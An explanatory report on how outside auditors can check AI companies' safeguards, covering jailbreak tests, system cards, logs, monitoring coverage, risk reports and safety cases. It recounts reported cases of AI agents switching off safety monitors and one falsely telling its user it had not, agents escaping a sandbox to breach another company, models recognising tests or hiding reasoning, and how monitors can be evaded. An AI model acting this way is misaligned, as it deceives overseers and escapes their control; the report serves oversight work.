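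Whether testers find a jailbreak still depends on who is searching. According to the security vendor Penligent, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 records that the AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. OpenAI reproduced and fixed the ones it learned of, which may explain why FAR.AI found none. The institute expected further testing to find similar methods.

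### Testing the version that customers get

The institute's test of GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, was sound but provides little evidence about the released product. Its experts took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but a configuration problem kept the institute from checking the final version, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The updates may well have worked, but the independent evidence covers only an earlier version.

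Outside testers often have little time to catch up with such changes. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio, a non-profit that assesses models' biological capabilities, five business days to test GPT-6 Astra. SecureBio got four and narrowed its assessment. AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20.

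Safeguards need testing after release because attackers keep developing new methods. In February 2026 the AI Security Institute presented an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, which a test from January could not have covered. OpenAI describes the institute's work on OpenAI's biological safeguards as an ongoing collaboration that is not tied to any one launch. OpenAI also runs regression tests, which retry all previously discovered jailbreaks on a new model to check that they are still blocked.

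### The Astra system card as a test report

Most readers see the results of such tests in a system card. The jailbreak section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes two tests of the model's own refusals. The first uses a fixed set of hostile prompts about biology, violence and cyberattacks, written by attack programs. OpenAI reports the share that the model refused, with 95% confidence intervals. In the second test, the attack programs adapt over several turns, and the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of *n* attempts. This is much closer to a real attack, because an attacker needs to succeed only once.

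Half of the fixed prompts in OpenAI's test came from an attack program that had not supplied any training data, and the adaptive attackers were also new to the model. OpenAI used unfamiliar attacks because a high score on familiar ones might show only that the model had learned those attacks rather than become more robust in general.

The comparison with earlier models is weaker evidence. OpenAI's attack programs wrote the fixed prompts to beat earlier GPT models, so those models' low scores partly reflect how the prompts were made, as OpenAI acknowledges. The same problem probably affects a comparison in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), where Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. A 91.5% refusal rate is also not high for a single layer of defence. If one person made ten independent attempts at that rate, at least one would get through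 about 59% of the time.

The card's jailbreak tests leave out the classifiers and other safeguards that OpenAI runs in production. OpenAI states this plainly, and it is a reasonable way to find out whether the model itself has improved. But these tests don't show how often an attack would get through the whole system. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI also warns that its checks will sometimes stop legitimate work, including work with no obvious connection to cybersecurity, but doesn't say how often.

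OpenAI keeps a change log at the top of the card. On 22 September, 19 days after publication, it corrected Astra's results on a set of health questions because it had misconfigured the test. An auditor would count the log in the card's favour because readers who relied on the old numbers can learn from it that those numbers were wrong.

### What a card has to state

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for reporting tests of whether a model has dangerous chemical or biological capabilities. The standard applies to benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions, and has 28 criteria in six groups. A report should explain which threat the test is relevant to and what result would rule the danger in or out. It should describe how the testers created the questions and marked the answers, which version of the model they used, which safeguards were active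 and how they tried to get the model's best performance. It should also give the results with their uncertainty, a comparison such as human experts' scores, and the reasoning behind the conclusion, including what would prove the conclusion false.

STREAM is a standard for reporting, so a card could meet every criterion and still describe a poor test. Where a detail would help an attacker, McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the developer show it to an independent body and include that body's statement in the card.

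The standard does not cover red-teaming, but most of it also applies to safeguard tests. A test report has to identify the version of the classifier and its settings as well as the model. It needs to give the red team's hours, skills, access and feedback in place of the effort made to get the model's best performance. The natural comparison is the same model without the safeguard. The refusal rate on ordinary traffic has to come from the same version as the attack results, or a developer can report one system's robustness alongside another's low refusal rate.

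*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applies STREAM to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, chosen because they were among the most detailed of spring 2025. Of the 23 criteria in its tally, eight were fully met by at least one report, another eight were met only partly, and seven were not met by any. No report included an example question, full details of how testers got the model to perform, or a concrete statement of what result would have overturned the conclusion.

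Some omissions changed what a reader would conclude. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a virology troubleshooting test, which suggested no progress. OpenAI had used a version in which the model picks one correct answer. When SecureBio, which made the test, later had both models identify every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with other Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores and found that the model beat the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three.

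All three reports came out before STREAM did, so their gaps do not show that anyone ignored the standard. NPR reported in autumn 2026 that details of how companies reached their results can be scant, which suggests that more recent cards still have similar problems. Conrad Stosz, who chairs an industry group of evaluators, told NPR that transparency was "quite poor overall right now". For a safeguard test, the most serious gap is probably the missing statement of what would prove the conclusion false. If a company has not said beforehand how many successful attacks would delay a release, it can call almost any number acceptable afterwards.

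### Models that recognise a test

Every test relies on the model behaving roughly as it would in use, an assumption that is becoming harder to defend. Forkast reports that when Astra reasoned at length, Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found signs in 41.1% of samples that the model was aware of being evaluated.

A model that recognizes it is being tested can distort the results. If it refuses more carefully when it detects a red team, its safeguards look stronger than they are. If it performs below its ability in a capability test, which researchers call sandbagging, the company may install weaker safeguards than it needs. Separate classifiers are less prone to this problem because they only score text.

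OpenAI checks the model's chain of thought, the working it writes out before it answers, for "metagaming", which is reasoning about how someone will grade, reward or monitor it. "Oversight gaming" is the narrower case in which the model also acts on that reasoning in a way that would undermine what the test result is supposed to mean. This method detects only reasoning that the model writes down. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) of Astra reports that the model controls its chain of thought better than GPT-5.6 Sol did and is less likely to put incriminating information in it. A fall in detected metagaming could therefore mean that the model is behaving better or that it is revealing less of its reasoning.

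OpenAI also found that, when instructed to evade its monitors, Astra could underperform in tests without being detected. This is evidence of ability and does not show that Astra does so unprompted.

OpenAI built a new test after its agents broke into another company's systems during a cyber evaluation. It took the hardest tasks from that evaluation and added "honeypots", tempting chances to attack the surrounding infrastructure instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of runs without production safeguards, and Astra never did. Zero attempts in 300 independent runs would put the rate below 1%, but only for situations that the model treats in the same way. If Astra recognised the honeypots, the result would be weak evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. On 9 September OpenAI added to the system card that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

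Developers have some partial remedies. OpenAI built some of its alignment tests after training, so the model could not have learned them. It also ran a simulation based on more than 54,000 real coding tasks from its own work. In that simulation, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Tasks like these are harder to tell apart from normal use than invented scenarios are, though a model may still notice differences that its testers missed.

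Researchers disagree about how useful the tests still are. Dan Selsam of OpenAI wrote that models are becoming so aware of their situation that "we are losing the ability to evaluate them" in settings where they believe nobody is watching. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies loss of control over AI, told NPR that results are hard to generalise beyond the settings tested. He nevertheless sees fairly strong evidence that current models do not game their tasks to pursue a long-term goal. Both could be right, since Mallen is describing current models and Selsam a trend. If Selsam is right, developers will have to rely more on monitoring models in actual use, which OpenAI has extended to all of Astra's tool use for outside customers.

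## Operating records: logs, alerts, approvals and exceptions

Operating records are made while a safeguard is in use, and an auditor needs them to find out whether it was running on a given day. Software writes some of them automatically, and staff fill in others.

### Six kinds of record

| Record | Who creates it | What a genuine entry proves |
|---|---|---|
| Access log for model weights | The storage system | An account opened or copied a file at a certain time |
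| Monitoring alert and case notes | Monitoring software, then whoever handles the alert | The monitor flagged something and someone recorded a decision |
| Deployment approval | The manager or committee with authority over releases | A named person allowed a stated use of a model |
| Change record for a safeguard | The engineer or AI agent making the change, and the reviewer | What changed, when, and who accepted it |
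| Training record | The personnel or security team | An employee completed a course |
| Register of exceptions and departures from policy | The compliance team | The company knew about a departure |

An access log records which account was used, not who used it, so a thief with a stolen password looks like an employee. It also omits any copy made outside the system that writes the log. Under plans that Anthropic published in October 2024 and called non-binding, employees would get only temporary access to model weights, after giving a justification, getting a colleague's approval and confirming with a hardware device. An auditor could compare the records of these steps and look for any access without a justification. Anthropic also planned to plant fake model weights as bait. Nobody has a legitimate reason to open such a file, so opening it should always trigger an alert, and a company could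 check this by having its own tester open one.

A team that gets hundreds of false alarms may close alerts in batches without investigating them, and in the register those cases look the same as ones that somebody investigated. Timestamps can help an auditor spot this, for example when forty cases were closed within a minute. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes time limits that an auditor could test. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring flags concerning activity. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The first limit runs from when the monitoring flags the activity, so the records could show that OpenAI met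 it even if the monitoring flagged the activity a day late.

An approval shows that someone with authority agreed, but they may have agreed before the evidence was ready. Anthropic's *Previous goals* includes a goal, retired in October 2026, under which the Responsible Scaling Officer could "(and usually will)" allow temporary internal use of a new model before the company had finished its alignment audit. The company then had to finish the audit and seek another approval within a "reasonable period of time". An auditor could check that the second approval existed but could hardly judge whether it was late, because the goal set no specific deadline. OpenAI describes a stricter order for Astra, in which the model must go through an alignment evaluation before it can be used internally.

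Approval forms are also easy to fill in after the fact. A manager who agrees by phone on Friday and fills in the form on Monday has probably done no harm, but someone could also fill in a form late to cover up a release that nobody approved. The time the system stored the form is better evidence than the date typed on it.

AI agents now make some of the changes that change records cover. In October 2026, two of OpenAI's agents weakened its monitoring during ordinary coding jobs, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI reveals how its own AI agents bypassed safety monitoring*. One, told not to send messages while searching a Slack channel, took this to include automatic security alerts and turned them off. The other removed monitoring from a program it was moving to a new system, then told the user that it had not. A change record based on that agent's summary would have been false, but comparing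 the old and new code would have revealed the deletion. OpenAI has since updated its automated code review to block attempts to switch off monitoring.

Training records are probably the weakest evidence in the table. A completion record shows only that someone clicked through the slides, and the list of people required to take the course may leave out contractors.

A register of departures from policy depends on people reporting them, so few entries can mean either few departures or little reporting. After finding four lapses in the first year of its policy, Anthropic concluded that it needed a better process for tracking compliance. In February 2026 it expanded the channels for reporting possible breaches and gave staff a way to raise questions about them informally. This should reveal more problems, but questions that staff settle informally may never reach the register.

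### Testing a sample of approvals

Suppose a company requires a second person to sign each deployment approval before the model goes into use, and it has 1,000 approvals on file for the year. An auditor draws 59 at random, checks the signatures and dates, and finds no deviations.

If 5% of the approvals were defective, the chance of drawing 59 good ones would be 0.95^59, or about 4.8%. The auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence that the deviation rate is below 5%. The formula is the same one used for clean trials, and it gives 59 as the smallest sample that works, since with 58 the chance is 5.1%. Nearly 50 of the 1,000 approvals could still be defective.

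Now suppose that one of the 59 has no second signature. If the true rate were 5%, the auditor would find one deviation or none about 20% of the time:

0.95^59 + 59 × 0.05 × 0.95^58 ≈ 0.048 + 0.151 ≈ 0.20

One deviation lowers the auditor's confidence that the rate is below 5% from 95% to 80%. At 95% confidence, the auditor can say only that the rate is below about 7.8%. The auditor would have needed a sample of 93 from the start to support the 5% limit despite one deviation. Drawing another 34 items after seeing the deviation provides slightly weaker evidence, because it gives the control a second chance to pass. If the auditor passes a control whenever those 34 have no deviations, a control with a true deviation rate of 5% will pass about 7.5% of the time.

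The deviation may also be due to chance. Even if only 1% of approvals are defective, a sample of 59 will include at least one about 45% of the time. An auditor therefore looks into the cause. A signature that came an hour late because the approver was on a plane matters much less than a forged one.

Random sampling works best for failures that happen often. If someone forged a single approval to release a dangerous model, a random sample of 59 from 1,000 approvals would include it only 5.9% of the time. When one failure could be catastrophic, the auditor has to examine every high-risk case.

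A sample of records, however large, cannot reveal events that were never recorded. Suppose staff deploy 1,000 models with approval and 150 without asking for it. An auditor could check all 1,000 approvals and find nothing wrong, although 13% of the 1,150 deployments broke the rule. To find the unapproved models, the auditor has to start from a list produced outside the approval process, such as the servers' list of running models, and look for each model's approval. A sample of Anthropic's classifier logs would have missed the 133 million contractor exchanges for the same reason.

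Gomez and colleagues place such checks in what they call system-level audits, which test whether logging captures the relevant interactions in live operation. They expect the results to stay current longer than results about models, because logging and access controls change less often. That may be optimistic for a company like OpenAI, which greatly expanded its monitoring within a few months in 2026.

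### What Anthropic plans to keep

Anthropic's policy calls for central logs of critical AI development, and the company wants to reach this state, which it calls "eyes on everything", by 1 January 2027. Its 2024 plans covered central storage only for the main security logs. The new goal extends to training because Anthropic wants to be sure that no attacker, employee or model has manipulated the training process.

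Anthropic's documents vary in how firmly they commit the company to keeping logs. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) states that the company "will comprehensively gather, centralize, and maintain logs" of all critical development work, but a footnote says this part of the policy only summarises commitments made elsewhere. The details are in the roadmap, whose goals Anthropic doesn't treat as hard commitments.

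The research threshold calls for these logs, but Anthropic declared the threshold met 52 days before the logging goal was due. An auditor would also need to know which activities count as critical and how long the company keeps the records. Records deleted after 90 days would be no help in investigating a model trained the previous spring.

How long to keep records is harder to decide for customers' conversations, because deleting them protects people's privacy. Anthropic offers many customers "zero data retention" so that they can be confident their sensitive information is safe. It says that doing this for everyone would greatly hamper its efforts to detect misuse. Without stored conversations, a classifier can still block a request as it arrives, but investigators cannot later connect a hundred harmless-looking questions that together amount to a plan, or run last month's conversations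 through a better classifier. Anthropic could screen its contractors' past exchanges only because it still had the text.

After its internal report on retention, Anthropic set no new goal with a target date. It said it had begun a major project to improve retention for certain future models and that other internal processes would keep the work progressing. It promised to explain its thinking publicly.

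Keeping more data is also risky, because a large store of private conversations attracts thieves. A company could compromise by keeping only the exchanges that its classifiers flag, but then it could not review what the classifiers missed.

### How much of its agents' activity OpenAI watches

The value of monitoring, like that of the classifier against biological weapons, depends on coverage (the share of activity the monitors read) and detection (the share of misconduct they catch in that activity).

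OpenAI disclosed in August 2026 that it had not monitored all training and use of models with tools. It had concentrated on internal use of its frontier models and on frontier reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, because it considered these the riskiest. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026), the July attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, began in internal cybersecurity evaluations where OpenAI's monitors for misaligned behaviour were not active.

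*Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes an exercise that produced an outside estimate of the system's coverage as it stood on 21 July. *Red Team Finds Gaps in OpenAI’s Agent Monitoring* (Cross, 2026) reports that 99.2% of internal traffic for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, was eligible for monitoring. For internal agents that reached models at least as strong as GPT-5.5 through a different interface, the share was roughly 75% to 94%, with substantial uncertainty in both directions. Some eligible traffic may still have gone unmonitored, since a fault could keep the system from reading it.

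By 18 August OpenAI had extended its rules to require monitoring of all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models at the level of GPT-5.6 Sol or above, and of all tool use by Astra. On 29 October it published an updated account, *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026). According to Diario TI's summary, OpenAI now monitors every reinforcement learning run, evaluation and tool-using environment for models at least as capable as Astra. It also monitors all internal Codex traffic and most work by models that it ranks above GPT-5.5 Thinking.

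OpenAI supplied this description itself, and the outside estimate predates the changes. Monitoring can also cover less than the rules require. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that OpenAI had seen several cases of agents launching software with monitoring switched off. The company plans to end jobs automatically if they do not meet its safety conditions, which would make it harder to run software unmonitored by accident.

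Monitors can cover most agent activity and still miss much of the misconduct. Suppose they cover 95% of activity, but half of all misconduct takes place in the other 5%. Even perfect monitors would then catch only half of the misconduct. This could well happen, because an agent that switches off its monitor moves its activity into the unmonitored part.

### How much the monitors catch

To measure how well its monitors detect misconduct, a company needs cases it knows about from another source. OpenAI replayed the recorded activity from the July attack with its new monitors running. They alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain them, and more than 30 hours before the agents had breached Hugging Face's systems. Diario TI notes that this is the company's own reconstruction, with no published independent validation.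 OpenAI had also expanded the monitors in response to this attack, so its engineers knew what they had to catch, and an attack they had never seen would be a better test.

A real case followed in September, when a model in training exploited a misconfiguration in DNS, the system that turns internet names into addresses, and reached the live internet. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the monitors flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. This is good evidence that somebody was reading the alerts, but it doesn't give a detection rate because nobody knows how many similar cases the monitors missed.

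OpenAI can partly estimate what its monitors miss. The monitors work in layers, so most activity gets only a lightweight check. Small classifiers called activation probes look for worrying patterns inside the model as it runs. An AI reviewer reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use, and passes suspicious cases to an investigating agent that can reconstruct the whole sequence of events. The reviewer mostly sees activity that the probes flag, but OpenAI also sends it a random 5% of the activity they don't flag, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised Actions*.

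If the reviewer found three real problems in that 5%, the probes would probably have missed about 60 in all, since 3 / 0.05 = 60. A single missed event has only a 5% chance of being sampled, but longer episodes are more likely to be caught. If OpenAI selects each piece of activity independently, the reviewer has a 95% chance of seeing at least one piece of a 59-piece episode, by the same arithmetic as the auditor's 59 approvals. The reviewer might not recognise a problem from one piece, though, and anything it overlooks isn't counted in the estimate.

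For frontier reinforcement learning and internal Codex use, OpenAI skips the probes and sends the activity to the reviewer. The reviewer checks it at the end of each turn and whenever the agent condenses its earlier work to free up space. OpenAI is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes, presumably because a turn can be long.

### AI systems as readers of the logs

Agents produce far more text than people can read. OpenAI estimates that automated monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors, though the share varies a great deal. To save computing power, a company might switch to a monitor that needs less or check less often, so an auditor needs a record of which monitor was running and with which settings.

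A reviewer model may also have learned from much the same data as the agent it monitors, so the two could make the same mistakes. Staff can estimate how often the reviewer is wrong by rereading some of its decisions. If they check 59 randomly chosen cases that it closed as harmless and agree with every decision, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of all such decisions were wrong.

Much of what the reviewer reads is text the agent wrote, and OpenAI finds Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Records that the agent does not write are therefore more valuable. Diario TI reports that for sensitive work, OpenAI compares the transcript with network logs and other system data before deciding whether to alert a person.

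### Records that are hard to alter unnoticed

An administrator who can switch off a control can often edit its log as well. Engineers can make such edits detectable by linking the entries. They use a hash, a short code computed from a text, which changes if anyone alters even one character of it. The hash stored with each entry covers both that entry and the hash before it:

*h*(*i*) = hash(entry *i*, *h*(*i* − 1))

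Anyone who changes entry 40 in a hash-chained log has to recompute the hash of every later entry. The company could still rebuild the whole chain, so an outsider needs to hold a copy of a recent hash. If the company sends its auditor the latest hash every Friday, it cannot later insert an approval dated last month without the chain failing to match the auditor's copy. This check does not detect entries that were false when they were made or events that nobody logged.

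Anthropic has also built a prototype that checks whether outputs come from a specific set of model weights. It worries that very capable attackers might modify a model after training, either to sabotage the company or to make the model serve their own goals. As part of this work, it began digitally signing all its internal token traffic, the stream of text pieces that its models process. Anthropic reports that the signatures have already caught one very rare and harmless integrity error. Catching an accidental error is a modest test, because an attacker would try to avoid detection.

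## Risk reports and safety cases

Logs can show that a classifier ran on a given day, and red-team tests can show how it held up against certain attackers, but someone at the company still has to judge whether the evidence as a whole shows that a model is safe enough to train or release. Anthropic records this judgement in periodic risk reports, which also describe its models' risks and the controls in place. OpenAI has begun to use safety cases, which safety-critical industries used long before AI companies did. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context.

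A safety case consists of a claim, evidence and an argument that connects them. For a bridge, the claim might be that it can carry 40-tonne lorries, and the evidence might be a load test. The argument explains why the result of a test on one dry afternoon can be expected to hold for years of traffic in all weathers. The argument is the part writers are most tempted to leave out, because the evidence seems sufficient without it.

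The claim also needs a standard. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) starts from the idea that developers should be able to explain why they think their systems are safe enough. It defines "safe enough" as not posing unacceptable risk, so somebody still has to decide how much risk is acceptable.

### A small case about biological weapons

A company might claim that "this model will not give meaningful help to a would-be bioweapon maker". Before collecting evidence, it has to specify the model version, the kind of person it has in mind and what counts as meaningful help. In its September report on misuse, Anthropic (2026) uses "uplift" to mean how much more harm someone causes with AI than without it, and looks at speed, scale and depth. Here, help could count as meaningful if it gets someone with an undergraduate biology degree materially further than textbooks and a search engine would.

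The simplest safety argument is that the model isn't capable enough to help anyone cause harm. If so, the company needs no safeguards and only has to collect capability tests as evidence. Anthropic says its 2025 models Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were well below the level at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research. It wrote of its current models that "we cannot make that same assurance", according to The Western Journal's *Anthropic Says It Stopped Foreign 'Bad Actors' from Using Claude AI*. A safety case for a current model therefore has to rest on safeguards, with a sub-claim for each way of accessing the model.

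| Sub-claim | Evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The public product blocks dangerous requests | Red-team results for the version customers get | A universal jailbreak |
| Customers exempt from the classifier are who they claim to be | Identity checks, approvals, logs of their use | An exemption granted to an impostor |
| Staff cannot misuse internal access | Screening records, monitoring of internal use | An account with no filter or log |
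| Nobody can steal the weights | Security tests, access logs | A copy outside the company's servers |

The argument is that these four routes are the only ones to the model and that each is closed. All the evidence in the table could be accurate and the claim still false if there is a fifth route. The case therefore depends on the list being complete, which none of the evidence tests.

Suppose the company will accept that 1% of dangerous attempts succeed, and red-teaming puts the rate for the listed routes at 0.5%. Now suppose 2% of attempts come through a forgotten route with no filter, where half succeed. The overall rate is

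0.98 × 0.005 + 0.02 × 0.5 ≈ 0.015

or about 1.5%, and two thirds of the successes come through the route that nobody examined. If attackers hear about it and a tenth of all attempts go that way, the rate rises above 5%. Better red-teaming of the public product would hardly change either figure.

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report failed in this way when it overlooked the contractors' platforms. The classifiers were off on those platforms, and even accurate test results for the classifiers could not have shown this.

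Another unlisted route turned up in April, according to The Next Web. A few contractors at data-labelling vendors had exploited a flaw to get an API key, a code that lets software use a model, and had used models outside their assigned work. The route stayed open for several weeks, and for about two of them it gave access to Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without the blocking biological classifiers. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, but it learned from an outside tip, so its own monitoring had not shown that its list of routes was incomplete.

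### What Anthropic's policy requires of a risk report

Each risk report, due every three to six months, covers all of Anthropic's publicly released models. It also covers internal models that the company judges could pose significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than models in earlier reports. At a minimum, that includes any internal model doing large-scale, fully autonomous research. If Anthropic releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it must publish a separate analysis of that model.

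For each threat, the company must present its evidence about what the models can do and how they behave, describe the controls in place on the coverage date, and discuss how effective they are. It must then assess the remaining risk, state whether it believes a model has crossed a threshold, and explain why the benefits justify the risk. If the risk is significant in absolute terms, Anthropic must acknowledge this even when competitors' models are just as dangerous.

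The report must also list noteworthy departures from the controls Anthropic described last time, any roadmap goals it missed, and its decisions since the last report to use in-scope models internally. Anthropic must consider whether those decisions still look reasonable. This may be the most useful part for an auditor, who can compare it line by line with an earlier text that the company can no longer change unnoticed.

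Anthropic's specialists assess the risks and draft the report. Colleagues then check it for weak methods and missing evidence, and the company usually asks trusted outsiders for comments. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer receive the draft and the comments and make a decision. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust receive the report and the internal criticism after that decision. They do not make the decision themselves, except where Anthropic relies heavily on comparisons with competitors.

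| Reader | Version |
|---|---|
| At least 200 employees | Full text |
| All staff with regular clearance | Minimal redactions |
| Board and Trust | The report, the decision and the internal feedback |
| Outside reviewers | Redactions only to comply with the law or protect legal rights |
| Public | Redacted, with each redaction disclosed and usually a brief reason |

Before July 2026, all regular-clearance staff were entitled to the full text. Anthropic narrowed access because some information could be important to the assessment but too sensitive to share throughout a growing company. The policy relies on the remaining readers to object if the public version misleads. At 200 people, the group is fairly large for that purpose, but they all work for Anthropic and their objections would concern confidential material. Anthropic must arrange an outside review if the Trust requests one. Otherwise,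 it must do so only if the report covers a model past the research threshold and the redactions would stop a reader from judging the conclusions.

### Tracing one rating in the August 2026 report

The latest risk report rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings as low, up from Anthropic's rating of very low in February. Misalignment here means that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend, for instance by sabotaging safety research.

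Anthropic breaks the argument into eight numbered claims. One is that the models probably lack strong covert capabilities, meaning abilities they could use without anyone noticing. Several concern how much misalignment there is, and they separately address the misalignment Anthropic knows about, severe and pervasive misalignment it may have missed, and context-dependent misalignment it may have missed. Other claims are that the company's controls would probably prevent the worst outcomes, that the risk from someone deliberately engineering a misaligned model is low, and that the analysis of threats is sufficient.

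The claim that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely" has four supports:

- Experience with earlier Anthropic models makes it "unlikely".
- Experiments with training processes designed to be adversarial make it "somewhat unlikely".
- The particular processes used to train these models make it "somewhat unlikely".
- The alignment assessment, a set of tests and investigations of the models' behaviour, makes it "unlikely".

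None of these supports is as strong as the conclusion, so the argument depends on how they combine. Suppose, for illustration, that experience with earlier models suggests a 20% chance of hidden misalignment, or odds of 1 to 4. Suppose also that each of the other three findings is three times as likely if the model is sound as if it is misaligned. If the findings are independent, the odds fall to 1 to 108 (4 × 3 × 3 × 3), a chance below 1%. If they could all be wrong for the same reason, they count as roughly one finding, and the odds fall only to 1 to 12, a chance of about 8%.

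Test results could mislead if models recognise tests and behave better in them. Anthropic lists this among the limitations of its argument, acknowledging that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes. The evidence is also uneven across the two models the argument covers, Mythos 5 and a somewhat more capable unreleased system called Model 2. Model 2 has not been through the full set of tests that Anthropic runs before a release.

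Anthropic gave a copy of Mythos 5 access to internal documents, Slack channels and code, and asked it whether the draft section misrepresented or omitted anything. After 24 minutes, the model produced a review that called the section candid and largely faithful but described one part as "more reassuring than the full record supports". The section relied on a mechanism for keeping certain data out of training, and that mechanism had failed repeatedly. According to Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité*, the failures involved a collection of alignment research. Some evaluations had also leaked into the training data, and a model that has seen a test in training may pass it without having the disposition the test is meant to detect.

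Anthropic called the criticisms fair and said that, with more time, it would have been worthwhile to address them in greater detail. It published the section anyway, along with the review. A Claude model is a poor independent source on Claude models, as the review noted, but anyone with the same access could check these particular findings against the records.

The published rating does not follow from the eight claims. Anthropic wrote that its arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'" and that it had raised the rating because of recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. According to Claude's review, senior people had argued both for and against raising it. Choosing the higher rating was prudent, but a reader who agreed with all eight claims would still arrive at the wrong rating, because the reason for raising it was not part of the argument.

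### OpenAI's safety cases for training

A periodic report comes too late to prevent harm that a model does during training. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. It wanted to use smaller runs and evaluations to "establish more evidence of alignment before proceeding", as quoted in Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026).

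In September OpenAI published a proposal, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi describes it as OpenAI's vision of how to make a safety case for training a new model, and says the company is trying to put it into practice. He is not sure it would be enough, but thinks full implementation would be far better than what the industry does now.

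OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes how models move through research, internal deployment and external deployment, and need a safety review to advance from one stage to the next. At each stage, OpenAI asks whether the combined protections are enough for what the model can do and what it has access to.

OpenAI does not think it can fully rely on a model's alignment during the research stage, so its safety argument depends on containment. It now trains frontier models without live internet access. It runs them in sandboxes with restricted privileges, adds further isolation with virtual machines and cuts the whole cluster off from the internet. Teams of its strongest models continually try to break out or to contact agents they should not be able to reach. OpenAI also measures "monitorability", which is how reliably a monitor can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour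 from a model's reasoning and actions. It requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training than it used to.

The main claim in a safety case would be that a run can continue without the model doing serious harm outside the cluster. The sub-claims would be that the containment holds against this model, that monitors would notice an escape attempt, and that the model is unlikely to make one. OpenAI calls its approach defence in depth, because the other layers should help if one fails. This works best when the layers fail for different reasons. If a model learned to keep its intentions out of its written reasoning, both the monitoring and the evidence of alignment would be weaker, and the case would depend almost entirely on containment.

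The standard is loose because "sufficient" does not specify how long the red-teaming models must fail to escape, how far monitorability may fall between two checkpoints, or which result would stop a run halfway. OpenAI writes that its determinations "may be reviewed" with its Safety Advisory Group, an internal body, and overseen by a committee of its foundation's board. Because of the word "may", an auditor who found no record of a review could not call that a breach.

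These gaps had practical consequences in October. OpenAI had halted training again after a model in its research environment gained limited internet access. It resumed frontier reinforcement learning on 1 October with additional safeguards. Three weeks later, METR and Redwood Research reported several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system, according to Singh's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. The vulnerabilities may have been minor, but if OpenAI had published a safety case listing the kinds of vulnerability that would suspend a run, outsiders could have judged whether these qualified.

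### What the EU asks for in a Model Report

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary route to showing compliance with the AI Act, is more specific about contents. A developer that signs the code agrees to give the EU's AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report when it puts one of its most powerful models on the European market. The report has to contain:

- a description of the model, how the developer built it and how it should behave, including what it should refuse
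- a justification for considering the risks acceptable, with the safety margins used
- the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold
- an account of how the developer decided to go ahead and whether outsiders had any influence on the decision
- the results of the risk analysis and evaluations, with methods and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation
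- the safety and security measures in place
- any reports by independent evaluators, or a justification for having none
- relevant changes in the wider risk landscape, such as new techniques that could make models more capable.

The developer must update the report if it has grounds to think that the justification has been materially undermined.

Reed and colleagues found that none of the company reports included an example question, a weakness that the random samples address. Five actual exchanges let an official see whether the marking makes sense, though they are far too few to verify a score. Anthropic used to require the safety margin of itself but replaced that requirement with more general wording in 2024.

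The most valuable item is probably the list of conditions under which the justification would fail. Anthropic's policy requires no direct equivalent, only plans to keep monitoring and reducing the risks. However, Anthropic has to publish its risk reports, while the Model Report goes to a regulator. The EU's report is also due only when a model goes on the market, so it could arrive after the kind of harm during training that OpenAI's process is meant to prevent.

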